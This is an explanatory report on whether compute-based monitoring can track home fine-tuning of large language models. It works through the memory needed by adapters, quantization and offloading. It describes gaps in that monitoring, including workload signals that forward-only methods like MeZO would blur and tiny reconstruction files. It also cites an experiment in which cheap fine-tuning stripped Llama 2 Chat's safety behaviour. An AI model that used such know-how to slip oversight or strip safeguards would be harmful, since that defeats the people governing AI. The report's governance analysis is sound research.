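# Can compute-based monitoring track the fine-tuning of large AI models on consumer hardware?

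## What is compute-based monitoring, and why does fine-tuning at home test it?

Compute-based monitoring means learning about AI development from the hardware it needs: the chips, the data centres that house them and the cloud accounts through which developers rent them. It is one part of compute governance, the wider effort to observe or control AI development through computing power. The approach was developed around the largest models, whose developers use thousands of specialised chips at a time. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, needs far less hardware, and people can now fine-tune fairly large models on their own computers.

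### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. A "70B" model has 70 billion of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its weights to predict the next token. Training sets the weights. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how far its prediction was from the actual next token, calculates a small change to each weight that would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. For a large model, the first stage of training, called pre-training, repeats this over trillions of tokens.

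Fine-tuning repeats the same training loop on a finished model (the base model) with a much smaller set of examples. A law firm might use it to teach a model the house style for contracts. AI companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses certain requests, and somebody else can use it to remove those refusals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) classes fine-tuning as an "enhancement" that typically takes much less computing than pre-training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts it at typically less than 1% of the computing used for pre-training.

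Fine-tuning a model at home requires its weights. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to these closed models. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall weights once they have published them, and that fine-tuning can bypass a model's built-in safeguards.

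### Operations and memory

Whether a given computer can train a given model depends on two quantities, and it is easy to confuse them.

A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train it, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, so a chip that is ten times slower can reach the same total by running ten times as long.

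The other is memory. AI training mostly runs on graphics chips (GPUs), which work fastest on data in their own attached memory. The top gaming cards have 24 to 32 GB of it. During ordinary training, that memory has to hold the weights and several more numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. If the data do not fit, the ordinary method fails at the first step, no matter how long the user is willing to wait. A 70B model in the common 16-bit format takes up 140 GB before training begins.

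Legal rules on AI training are mostly based on the number of operations used, but it was mainly memory that kept large models off home computers. A technique that reduces the memory needed can therefore let a large model fit on a gaming card, and a regulator who counts operations would have no reason to notice the change.

### Why policy came to watch hardware

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, make the fullest case for focusing on hardware. They divide the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, which is very hard to take back once published. They cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that they have four useful properties.

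Large concentrations of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip of that period, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the size class used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023. Access to chips is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it. Computing power is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips, look up their speed and estimate what a cluster could train. The supply chain is also concentrated. According to the paper's figures, which date from 2020 to 2023, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

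Ownership has become more concentrated since then. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though it warns that its data do not capture every owner. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. The companies that own the chips often aren't the ones that train on them. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies, so a few cloud companies could observe much of frontier development.

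The case for monitoring compute rests on the observation that models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Developers have therefore spent more on compute, and the amount used to train notable models has doubled roughly every six months since 2010. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the legal blog Inside Privacy, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. No publicly known model had reached that level when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

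They also explain why they would not rely only on rules about how AI is used. A single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that finding every computer with a copy would be extremely difficult, so they want oversight to begin during development, when the hardware is large and visible. Fine-tuning at home is a form of development, but this argument fits it poorly because the hardware it needs is closer to what is needed to run a single copy.

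Four instruments recur in laws and proposals.

- A compute threshold attaches legal duties to a model once its training passes a set number of operations; *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) lists reporting, capability evaluations and incident monitoring among those duties.
- Chip-level reporting would have the chip itself keep a record, or supply proof, of where it is or what it has computed.
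- A know-your-customer (KYC) rule obliges a cloud company to establish who is renting its chips and, in some cases, to tell the government.
- A register of large clusters obliges owners to declare how much computing power they have and where it stands.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, combined a compute threshold with a requirement to report large computing clusters and a know-your-customer rule for foreign cloud customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

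### What the case for hardware leaves out

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a capability that needs a monitored data centre today may not need one later, because better algorithms reduce the computing required for any given level of performance and each dollar buys more operations every year. They argue that the most capable models will still need the most compute for as long as scaling keeps improving performance, so regulators will be able to track those models even as they lose track of less capable ones. That seems right, but it concerns only relative capability, so it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about a specific thing that a model no better than last year's can do.

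Specialised models are another gap. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans at its task with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of the compute behind models like GPT-4. The paper also discusses changes made after training, the gap that matters most for home users. It cites an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used one GPU to remove the safety behaviour of Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, by fine-tuning it. The model then answered the vast majority of harmful requests. For small models and small-scale use, the paper concludes that hardware measures could not reliably reach the machines people would use, and that policy would need other tools.

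The first of their five guardrails for compute governance is to exclude small-scale AI computing and, as far as possible, consumer hardware. This is partly to protect privacy, since monitoring people's computers would expose much of their lives. They also worry about the economic cost and about giving governments control over an everyday resource. The exclusion also seemed to sacrifice little oversight. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules could cover the hardware that mattered and leave nearly everybody else untouched. They write that renting enough capacity to reach the executive order's threshold would have cost at least $100 million (the prices and chip speeds in their footnote imply nearer $500 million), so no hobbyist would have crossed it by accident.

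US export controls make a similar distinction, with exceptions for consumer-grade chips. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the think tank IAPS recommends keeping the distinction for now, mainly because nobody has proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not get around. It asks the government to monitor where consumer cards go in the meantime.

Sastry and colleagues accept that the line may blur. They see no fundamental obstacle to training models on many linked gaming cards, despite a loss of efficiency, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer algorithms that could let large runs spread across separate sites with slower connections. Both concerns are about combining small machines into a large system, which fine-tuning at home does not require. The most compute-intensive training happened earlier in a data centre, quite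 possibly under full observation, and the resulting model was then released for download. Sastry and colleagues also compare how governable the various inputs and outputs of AI are. They rate compute "high" on all four properties, but rate a trained model "low" on both detectability and quantifiability. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model uses a trained model in place of most of the compute they would otherwise need.

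### What "track" could mean

A claim that a government can or cannot "track" fine-tuning is hard to assess until it is clear what the government would know. Tracking involves five steps, starting with the hardware, and each is harder than the one before.

1. **That a card exists.** A sales record would do. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which manufacturers and resellers report every transfer of a data-centre AI chip, each with its own identifier.
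2. **Where it is.** A registry gives the last reported holder, which is no help if the holder has sold the chip on quietly. Location verification would check the claim independently, usually from the time a signal takes to travel to the chip and back.
3. **That it is training a model.** The same card can render a game, run a finished model or train one. Telling these apart from outside signals is called workload classification. In data centres network traffic gives a clue, because a cluster that serves users exchanges data with the internet constantly, while a training cluster mostly reads from local storage.
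4. **Which model it is training.** A chip receives only a stream of very low-level instructions, with no model's name attached. The proposals for this step depend on secure logs that a developer would later present to an inspector.
5. **For what purpose.** Here the arithmetic is no guide at all. Much the same multiplications could produce a tutor or a tool for fraud, and the difference lies in the training data and in what the person means to do with the result.

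Different policies need different steps. An export-control officer looking for smuggled chips can stop at step 2. Enforcing a compute threshold requires step 3 and a count of operations. A government that wants to know who is stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model needs steps 4 and 5, but could skip the first three if the person posts the modified model online under a descriptive name. The ladder lists the steps in the order compute-based monitoring takes them, starting from the hardware.

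### The example run

For example, someone with two 24 GB gaming cards in a desktop computer can fine-tune a dense 70B model, which uses all its weights for every token, on 10 million tokens, about as much text as eighty novels. The two cards together hold 48 GB, about a third of what the weights occupy in 16-bit form. The run is possible because the owner stores the base model at 4 bits per weight (quantization) and leaves it frozen, training only a small set of added weights called an adapter.

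Consumer hardware here means a desktop like that one, built from parts on public sale, with one or a few gaming cards and up to about 256 GB of main memory, the slower and cheaper memory that serves the ordinary processor. Epoch AI has estimated that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the best in the world from six to twelve months earlier, though it cautions that small models often do better on benchmarks than in real use. That estimate is for running models, which takes less memory than training them.

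A high-memory server may contain the same gaming cards as a home computer, but it has server processors and roughly 500 GB or more of main memory. Some fine-tuning methods use that memory to hold whatever does not fit on the card. A report that someone fine-tuned a very large model "on one gaming GPU" may therefore describe a machine that few people have at home, and the amount of main memory is the figure to check.

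## How do adapters and quantization cut the memory that fine-tuning needs?

Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight in a model, takes about a terabyte of GPU memory for a 70B model. The two gaming cards in the example run have 48 GB together. The weights take up only 140 GB of the terabyte, and most of the rest is working data that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Adapters remove nearly all of that working data, and quantization then shrinks the weights.

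### What full fine-tuning keeps in memory

Each training step begins with a forward pass, which runs text through the model and measures the prediction error. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates each weight's gradient, which indicates how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly.

Most programs then update the weights with an algorithm called Adam. Adam does not apply the gradient g directly. For each weight it keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and a running average of their squares, v:

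m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The constants β₁ and β₂ are slightly below 1 and set how quickly the averages discount old gradients. The algorithm then moves each weight in proportion to m/√v, so a weight moves further when its gradient keeps the same sign than when it fluctuates. The two averages, m and v, are the optimizer state and have to stay in memory between steps, usually as 32-bit numbers of 4 bytes each.

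| What the memory holds | Bytes per weight | For a 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 560 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit (optional) | 4 | 280 GB |

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts the first three rows, which total 12 bytes per weight, or at least 840 GB for a 70B model. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) adds the fourth row, the master copy, for a total of 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 GB for the same model. The program adds up the updates in this more precise copy because a 16-bit number carries only a few significant digits, and a single update is often so small that rounding would erase it.

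Other published figures differ for similar reasons. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives more than 780 GB for a 65B model, which matches 12 bytes per weight. *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives 58 GB for a 7B model, or about 8 bytes per weight, because its estimate uses 16-bit storage for everything, including Adam's averages. Some programs store the averages in 8 bits, which lowers the total further. The percentage of memory that a paper claims to save therefore depends a good deal on which of these baselines it uses.

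All of these items scale with the size of the model. Activations, the intermediate results that each layer produces during the forward pass, also scale with the amount of text in each step. The backward pass needs them to calculate the gradients, so the simple approach is to store them all until then. For long texts or large batches, they can use more memory than anything else.

Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory that activations take up. The program keeps the activations at a few points in the model, discards the rest, and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. According to Yang and Wen, this saves over 80% of activation memory but requires about 30% more computing. The increase is roughly a third because a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so repeating the forward pass raises the total from three units of work to four.

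### Adapters: training a small addition

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced what is now the standard adapter, low-rank adaptation. Nearly all of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of k input numbers, x, into a list of d output numbers, Wx. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds a second route from input to output:

output = Wx + BAx

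Here A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r, called the rank, is small. The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can alter any part of W, but the program trains only the r(d + k) numbers in A and B instead of the d × k numbers in W. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the behaviour of the base model.

Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model close in size to the one in the example run, has 80 layers that are 8,192 numbers wide. A square matrix of that width contains 67.1 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it contains 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% as many. Adapters on every large matrix in the model contain about 210 million trained numbers altogether, or about 0.3% of the model's weight count.

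Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapters need so few numbers because the change a model needs to learn a new task is much simpler than the model itself. In their tests on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two was enough for some tasks, while an unrestricted update can have a rank as high as 12,288. Researchers still disagree about how often adapters match full fine-tuning on harder tasks.

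Adapters save memory because the program never updates the frozen weights, so it keeps no gradients, optimizer state or master copy for them. Each frozen weight therefore takes 2 bytes instead of 12 or 16. Only the adapter's weights still need the full 12 or 16 bytes each, which adds a few gigabytes.

LoRA alone cannot reduce the remaining 2 bytes per weight, because the forward and backward passes need all of the model's weights, including the frozen ones. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA cut the memory for fine-tuning GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is 2 bytes for each of its 175 billion weights. A 70B model would still need 140 GB.

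LoRA does not remove the need to store activations either. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, found that full fine-tuning of a 13B model took 12 times as much memory as running it, while methods that train only a small fraction of the parameters still took 6 times as much. Because the adapters are spread through all the layers, the backward pass still has to go through every layer. Home users therefore combine adapters with checkpointing.

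An adapter is also a small file. Hu and colleagues trained one for GPT-3 that took up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the model. An adapter's owner can store it separately and load it alongside the base model, or add BA to W once to get an ordinary model of the original size.

### Quantization: storing the frozen weights in fewer bits

Quantization shrinks the model's weights, which still take up 140 GB with LoRA. It replaces each 16-bit weight with a shorter code that stands for an approximate value. A 4-bit code can represent only 16 values, so the program needs a good set of values and a way to scale them to the weights being quantized.

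The method of Dettmers and colleagues splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, so that every result falls between −1 and 1. It then replaces each result with the code for the nearest level and stores the block's largest absolute value separately as a scaling constant. Small blocks limit how many weights are squeezed into a few levels near zero by one unusually large weight.

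Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.08 and the program needs to store a weight of 0.02. It divides 0.02 by 0.08 to get 0.25, then stores the 4-bit code for the nearest level, 0.246. To use the weight later, it looks up 0.246 and multiplies by 0.08 to get 0.0197, an error of about 1.5%.

Trained weights mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so evenly spaced levels would waste codes on the rarely used ends of the range. Dettmers and colleagues designed a format called 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), whose levels should each be used about equally often when weights follow a bell curve. The levels are about 0.08 apart near zero and nearly 0.3 apart at the ends. They compared formats on models of up to 13 billion parameters by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. Average perplexity was 34.3 with plain 4-bit integers, 29.5 with the better of two ordinary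 4-bit floating-point formats, and 27.4 with NF4.

The sixteen levels of a 4-bit weight are enough to run a model but too coarse to train one directly. A single training step might change a weight by a thousandth of its value, and rounding would undo the change. Dettmers and colleagues point out that earlier quantization methods worked for running models but failed in training. Their method, QLoRA, freezes the 4-bit weights and trains a LoRA adapter in 16-bit numbers on top. Whenever the program reaches a 4-bit matrix, it unpacks the matrix into 16-bit form and multiplies at that precision, so QLoRA saves memory but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

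Two further techniques, double quantization and paged optimizers, help the method fit on particular cards. The scaling constants take 32 bits for every 64 weights, or half a bit per weight, which would add over 4 GB to a 70B model. Double quantization compresses the constants in blocks of 256, which reduces this to 0.127 bits per weight. Paged optimizers handle brief peaks in memory use, such as those from an unusually long text, by moving the optimizer state into the computer's main memory when the card runs out of room and fetching it back for the update. A 33B model does not quite fit on a 24 GB card without paged optimizers.

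By combining these parts, Dettmers and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65B model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, so a single professional card was enough. They also trained a 33B chatbot in under 12 hours on one 24 GB gaming card.

"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" also tested whether 4-bit storage made the results worse. On models of up to 3B, where full 16-bit fine-tuning was feasible for comparison, QLoRA matched it on standard language tests. Models from 7B to 65B were compared with 16-bit LoRA on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. QLoRA averaged 53.1% and 16-bit LoRA 53.0%, while an ordinary 4-bit format scored about a point lower. Getting results this good required adapters on every large matrix in the model. The original LoRA practice of adapting only some of the attention matrices fell short of full fine-tuning.

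These results are good evidence that going from 16 to 4 bits reduces performance only slightly, at least on the models and tests of 2023. They are weaker evidence that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning on large models. Dettmers and colleagues say they did not establish this at 33B and 65B because the comparison would have cost too much. Their best-known claim, that the 65B chatbot reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance, rests on 80 prompts judged by GPT-4, and they warn that the margins of error were wide.

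### The memory for the example run

The example run fine-tunes a dense 70B model with QLoRA. The figures below assume a rank-16 adapter on every large matrix, gradient checkpointing, and training on one 1,024-token text at a time.

| Item | How the figure comes about | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 70 billion × 4 bits | 35 GB |
| Scaling constants | 70 billion × 0.127 bits | 1.1 GB |
| Adapter, with its gradients and optimizer state | 210 million × 12 to 16 bytes | 2.5 to 3.4 GB |
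| Activations | Checkpoints for 80 layers, plus working space | 2 to 3 GB |
| Total | | 41 to 43 GB |

The total is under 48 GB, so the run fits on two 24 GB cards. It does not fit on a single 24 or 32 GB gaming card, because the 4-bit weights alone take 35 GB. With two cards, the program can put the first 40 layers on one and the last 40 on the other, and pass the intermediate results between them. This leaves about 3 GB free on each card.

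One measurement suggests that the estimate is about right. In *ModuLoRA*, Yin, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that QLoRA needed 36.7 GB to fine-tune a 65B model on very short texts with a smaller adapter, which scales to 39.5 GB for a 70B model. Actual runs can need more memory than the table shows. For example, some programs leave the model's vocabulary tables in 16-bit form, which can add around 3 GB and use up half the margin.

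Longer texts need more memory. The checkpoints in the table take 1.3 GB for 1,024 tokens, and at 8,192 tokens they would take 10.7 GB and push the total past 48 GB. Training on long documents would therefore require cutting them into pieces or moving some of the data off the cards. A larger training set makes the run longer but doesn't increase the memory it needs, because the program reads the text from disk a little at a time, and even ten million tokens fit easily on a disk.

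### Going down to two bits

Yin and colleagues showed that a 65B model with 2-bit weights can fit on a single 24 GB card, taking 21.8 GB. Their method, ModuLoRA, trains adapters much as QLoRA does but accepts weights from any quantization method, including more elaborate ones that choose the codes to limit errors in the model's output.

That figure applies to processing one text at a time, each at most 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. At the same ratio, a 70B model would take 23.5 GB, leaving almost no memory on a 24 GB card for longer texts. A 32 GB card would have more room. The example run could then fit on one card, depending on how much quality its owner would give up.

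Yin and colleagues describe the loss as small, and their tests support this for the largest model. After instruction training, the 65B model scored 44.7% on a set of hard reasoning tasks with 8-bit weights, 43.7% with 4-bit and 43.5% with 2-bit. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 2-bit version scored slightly higher than the others. Smaller models lost more. A 13B model dropped from 36.8% on the reasoning tasks at 8 bits to 33.8% at 2 bits.

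The reasoning test may understate the damage from compression, though. The 65B model scored 42.6% on it without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning made little difference at any precision and compression had little improvement to undo. The model's perplexity on ordinary text worsened from 3.84 at 4 bits to 5.04 at 3 bits, even though its reasoning score barely moved. Storing weights at 2 bits is probably good enough for narrow tasks such as sorting or summarising texts, but whether it preserves the model's other abilities is less clear.

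ModuLoRA's adapter does not merge easily into the compressed weights, so the two have to run side by side. Yin and colleagues also name a safety limitation, that training on widely available hardware "may make finetuning too easy".

### Methods that do without adapters

GaLore, a method from Zhao and colleagues, reduces the memory needed to train all of a model's weights. It calculates the full gradient for a weight matrix, compresses it to a much smaller matrix, and keeps Adam's averages only for the compressed version. It then expands the result to update every weight. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of training algorithms, explains that the low-rank structure in GaLore reduces the optimizer's memory use, whereas in LoRA it limits what the model can learn. GaLore recalculates the compression every few hundred steps, so over time the updates can go in many different directions.

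For the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, Adam normally keeps 134 million numbers. GaLore at rank 1,024 keeps 25 million, including those that describe the compression. Zhao and colleagues combined GaLore with 8-bit averages and a routine that updates each layer as soon as its gradient is ready, then discards the gradient. This let them train a 7B model in 22 GB, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card.

Zhao and colleagues present GaLore as a way to pre-train a 7B model on a gaming card, and its memory use is low enough for that. Their own 7B run used 64 data-centre GPUs and covered 19.7 billion tokens, a small fraction of the trillions in a full pre-training run. For fine-tuning, GaLore is limited by the need to keep every weight trainable. In the form they tested, the weights remain in 16 bits, so a 70B model would still need at least 140 GB. *GaLore 2* (2025), a follow-up aimed at large-scale pre-training,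 lists integration with multi-GPU training and behaviour at realistic scale as problems that the first version left open.

Malladi and colleagues developed MeZO, a method that trains without a backward pass. It shifts all of the weights slightly in a random direction and measures the error, then shifts them the opposite way and measures it again. The difference between the two errors shows which way along that direction lowers the error and how steeply, and the program moves the weights accordingly. Storing the random direction would take as much memory as the model, so the program keeps only the seed of its random number generator and regenerates the direction when needed. Training then takes about the same memory as running the model. On one 80 GB data-centre GPU, MeZO could train a 30B model, compared with 2.7B for ordinary full fine-tuning.

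MeZO's steps are faster than those of ordinary fine-tuning, but it needs many more because each yields very little information. A 13B model took 20,000 steps with MeZO and 625 with ordinary fine-tuning. MeZO came within one percentage point of full fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. However, it reached at most 70% on one test of textual inference, compared with 84% for full fine-tuning, and 61% on a test of word meanings, compared with 70%. It worked only when the researchers phrased each task as a prompt that resembled the model's original training.

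Two features of MeZO matter for monitoring even if few people use it. First, a program can rebuild the fine-tuned model from the base model, the seed and one number per step, without the training data. For a 66B model, the seed and numbers fit in a file of less than 0.1 MB. Second, MeZO trains using only forward passes, which are what a GPU performs when it runs a finished model. This would make its workload harder to classify from outside signals than ordinary training, which alternates forward and backward passes.

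### Current models and the limits of 4-bit storage

Researchers still use QLoRA with its design largely unchanged. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) uses it to fine-tune a model that predicts what proteins do. The paper relies on free software libraries and uses NF4, double quantization and paged optimizers as Dettmers and colleagues described them. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) uses the same combination for a language task.

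Larger gaming cards have done much less than adapters and quantization to make fine-tuning big models possible on consumer hardware. According to Yang and Wen, the memory on a top gaming card rose by a third, from 24 GB in 2020 to 32 GB in 2025. QLoRA alone cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65B model by a factor of more than 16.

Newer open-weight models are harder to fit in memory, partly because many use a mixture-of-experts design. Each token passes through only a small part of such a model, which saves arithmetic, but different tokens use different parts, so all the weights have to be available. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models in Yuan and colleagues' tests, has about 120 billion weights. At 4 bits each, they take 60 GB, which is more than two 24 GB cards hold and nearly all of the 64 GB on two 32 GB cards. A model with a trillion weights would take 500 GB at 4 bits per weight and,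 as Yin and colleagues note, 125 GB even at one bit.

Memory needs also depend on the kind of training. All of the QLoRA figures above come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example texts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the program adjusts the weights according to how well they score. Generating the answers takes extra working memory, which grows with their length and number. Many versions also compare the model with an unmodified copy of itself, to keep it from drifting too far. With adapters, this comparison takes almost no extra memory, because the frozen base model with the adapter switched off can serve as the copy. But a separate model that scores the answers would need its own memory. Dettmers and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning in their experiments, so their "65B in 48 GB" figure does not cover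 it.

All of these methods need at least enough memory to hold the frozen weights. If the compressed weights exceed the memory on the graphics cards, a smaller adapter or an optimizer that uses less memory cannot make the model fit, and the owner has to buy more cards or keep part of the model in main memory or on disk.

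## How large a model can a home machine fine-tune by using main memory and disk?

Developers report that a desktop with one 24 GB gaming card and 256 GB of main memory can train every weight of a model of up to 24B parameters at close to normal speed, or up to 90B more slowly if the program also uses the disk. The headline results are for much larger models, of 120B and even 671B. Those results appear to be genuine, but they came from machines with several hundred gigabytes to 1.5 TB of main memory.

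All of these results depend on offloading, which means keeping some or all of the data needed for training in main memory or on disk and moving it to the card only when needed. Offloading saves memory on the card but requires constant traffic between the card and the rest of the computer. The size of the model a machine can train therefore depends on how much main memory it has, and the training speed depends largely on whether this traffic slows the card.

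### How offloading works

The layers of a model do their work one after another, so the card never needs the whole model at once. In current systems a training step goes roughly like this:

1. The program copies the first layer's weights from main memory to the card. While the card runs the text through that layer, the second layer's weights are already on their way. The program then frees the space that the first layer took up, and continues like this to the last layer.
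2. The backward pass starts at the last layer. Each layer's weights travel to the card again, and the card calculates that layer's gradients.
3. The gradients travel back to main memory.
4. The computer's ordinary processor (the CPU) updates the layer's weights with Adam. The optimizer state stays in main memory throughout. Meanwhile the card works on the next layer.

The update runs on the CPU, the slower chip, because it involves very little arithmetic but touches every number that Adam keeps. According to Yuan and colleagues, doing it there avoids four times as much data movement, and the link to the card is the bottleneck.

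With this arrangement, the card needs room for only a layer or two, plus activations. Yuan and colleagues showed this by expanding a model from 28 layers to 180, which increased its size from 7.6B parameters to 43B. The memory set aside on the card stayed at 3.83 GB throughout, while main memory use rose from 115 GB at 10.9B parameters to 418 GB at 43B.

Offloading also has little effect on the trained model's accuracy. Yuan and colleagues trained a 7B model on mathematics problems with their offloading system, MegaTrain, and the model answered 89.0% of the test questions correctly, compared with 88.9% after ordinary training.

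Yang and Wen trace the idea of using main memory and disk to two systems from 2021. ZeRO-Offload moved gradients and optimizer state to main memory, and ZeRO-Infinity added the disk. Both were designed mainly for machines with several GPUs, and both leave the GPU idle while the CPU finishes its updates. Newer systems are faster mostly because they remove that wait.

### When offloading costs no speed

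The link between a desktop's main memory and its graphics card carries about 26 GB per second in practice, which is far slower than the card's own memory. The traffic costs nothing, though, if it finishes while the card is busy with something else. Yang and Wen give a condition for each half of the training step:

forward pass: computing time for a layer ≥ time to load the next layer

backward pass: computing time for a layer ≥ time to send back its gradients + time to update its weights

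The backward condition is usually harder to meet. Yang and Wen timed the backward pass for a 14B model on an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, using texts of 1,024 tokens.

| Texts per step | Card computes one layer | Transfer and update | Share of time the card is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 170 ms | 197 ms | 93.1% |
| 32 | 340 ms | 220 ms | 96.9% |
| 64 | 660 ms | 220 ms | 98.4% |

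Doubling the number of texts doubles the computing, because every token passes through the layer. It hardly affects the other column, because the layer has the same number of weights and gradients regardless of how much text it processes. The card has to wait at 16 texts but no longer does at 32.

A larger model does not need a larger batch to meet the condition, because the time to compute a layer and the time to transfer and update it both grow roughly in proportion to its number of weights. Yang and Wen found that the batch needed was about the same for a 3B model, with 77 million weights per layer, as for a 72B model, with 878 million.

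Large batches leave small jobs with few updates. A batch of 32 texts of 1,024 tokens each uses about 33,000 tokens per update, so the example run's 10 million tokens would give only about 300 updates. Someone with a much smaller set of examples may prefer smaller batches, even though the card would then spend part of its time waiting.

### What fits in a home computer

With the traffic hidden, main memory limits the size of the model. Yang and Wen's system, SlideFormer, trains all of a model's weights and keeps about 12 bytes per weight in main memory: a 32-bit master copy and Adam's two averages. It avoids the usual extra 4 bytes per weight for 16-bit weights and gradients because all the layers share one small buffer for the weights and another for the gradients.

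In tests on a high-end PC with an RTX 4090, a desktop processor and 256 GB of main memory, models of up to 24B parameters trained at over 95% of the card's peak performance. A PC with 128 GB of main memory and a less powerful gaming card can reportedly fine-tune an 8B model with almost no loss of speed. All of these tests used synthetic text and measured training speed, not how well the models learned.

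The 24B figure looks slightly high for main memory alone. At 12 bytes per weight, a 24B model takes 288 GB, more than the PC's 256 GB, so some of the optimizer state was presumably on disk. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured about 15 GB of main memory per billion weights in *SlideDP*, a later system from the same group. At that rate, the limit for 256 GB would be nearer 18B. By these two estimates, a more ordinary desktop with 64 GB could hold only about 4B or 5B.

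MegaTrain reports a second measurement on a gaming card. Yuan and colleagues trained a 14B model on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020, in a workstation with 251 GB of main memory. The workstation processed 341 tokens per second. At that rate, the example run's 10 million tokens would take about eight hours. ZeRO-Offload ran out of memory on the same task.

MegaTrain's memory figures are harder to accept. Yuan and colleagues report 104 GB of main memory for the 14B run, or about 7 bytes per weight, although by their own accounting it needs at least 12. Yang, Lin and colleagues measured around 227 GB when they ran MegaTrain on an 8B model with four cards. Using four cards probably explains some of the difference, but anyone estimating what a home machine can fine-tune should probably assume 12 to 15 bytes per weight and treat lower figures with caution.

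#### Adding the disk

SlideFormer can also move activations and optimizer state to solid-state drives. Yang and Wen report that this cuts main memory use by 60 to 80% and speed by 30 to 50%. On the 256 GB PC, it raised the largest trainable model from 24B to 90B.

Training slows down because each update has to read and rewrite the whole optimizer state. For a 90B model, Adam's averages alone take up 720 GB, so each step moves about 1.4 TB to or from the disk. Yuan and colleagues put the speed of solid-state drives at 5 to 14 GB per second, so one drive would need two to five minutes per step. Adding drives speeds this up almost in proportion to their number, according to Yang and Wen. With 33,000 tokens per step, the card would be busy for two to three minutes anyway, which limits the slowdown. On these assumptions, the 10 million tokens would take about a day.

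A day is a reasonable wait for one run, but fine-tuning usually takes several attempts to get the data and settings right. In a comment on their paper on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Yang and Wen describe training models above 100B parameters on a single GPU as mainly "a systems stress test". They say 3B to 14B is the realistic range for productive work on gaming cards.

#### Offloading with an adapter

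SlideFormer and MegaTrain both train every weight. Someone who is content with an adapter needs much less main memory.

With offloading, the example run would need one gaming card instead of two. The frozen 70B model would take up about 36 GB of main memory at 4 bits per weight, or 140 GB in its original 16-bit form, and either would fit in a desktop with 256 GB. In 16-bit form, each step would send the 140 GB to the card twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, which would take about 11 seconds in total. A batch of roughly 4,000 tokens would keep an RTX 4090 busy for that long, so the traffic is manageable.

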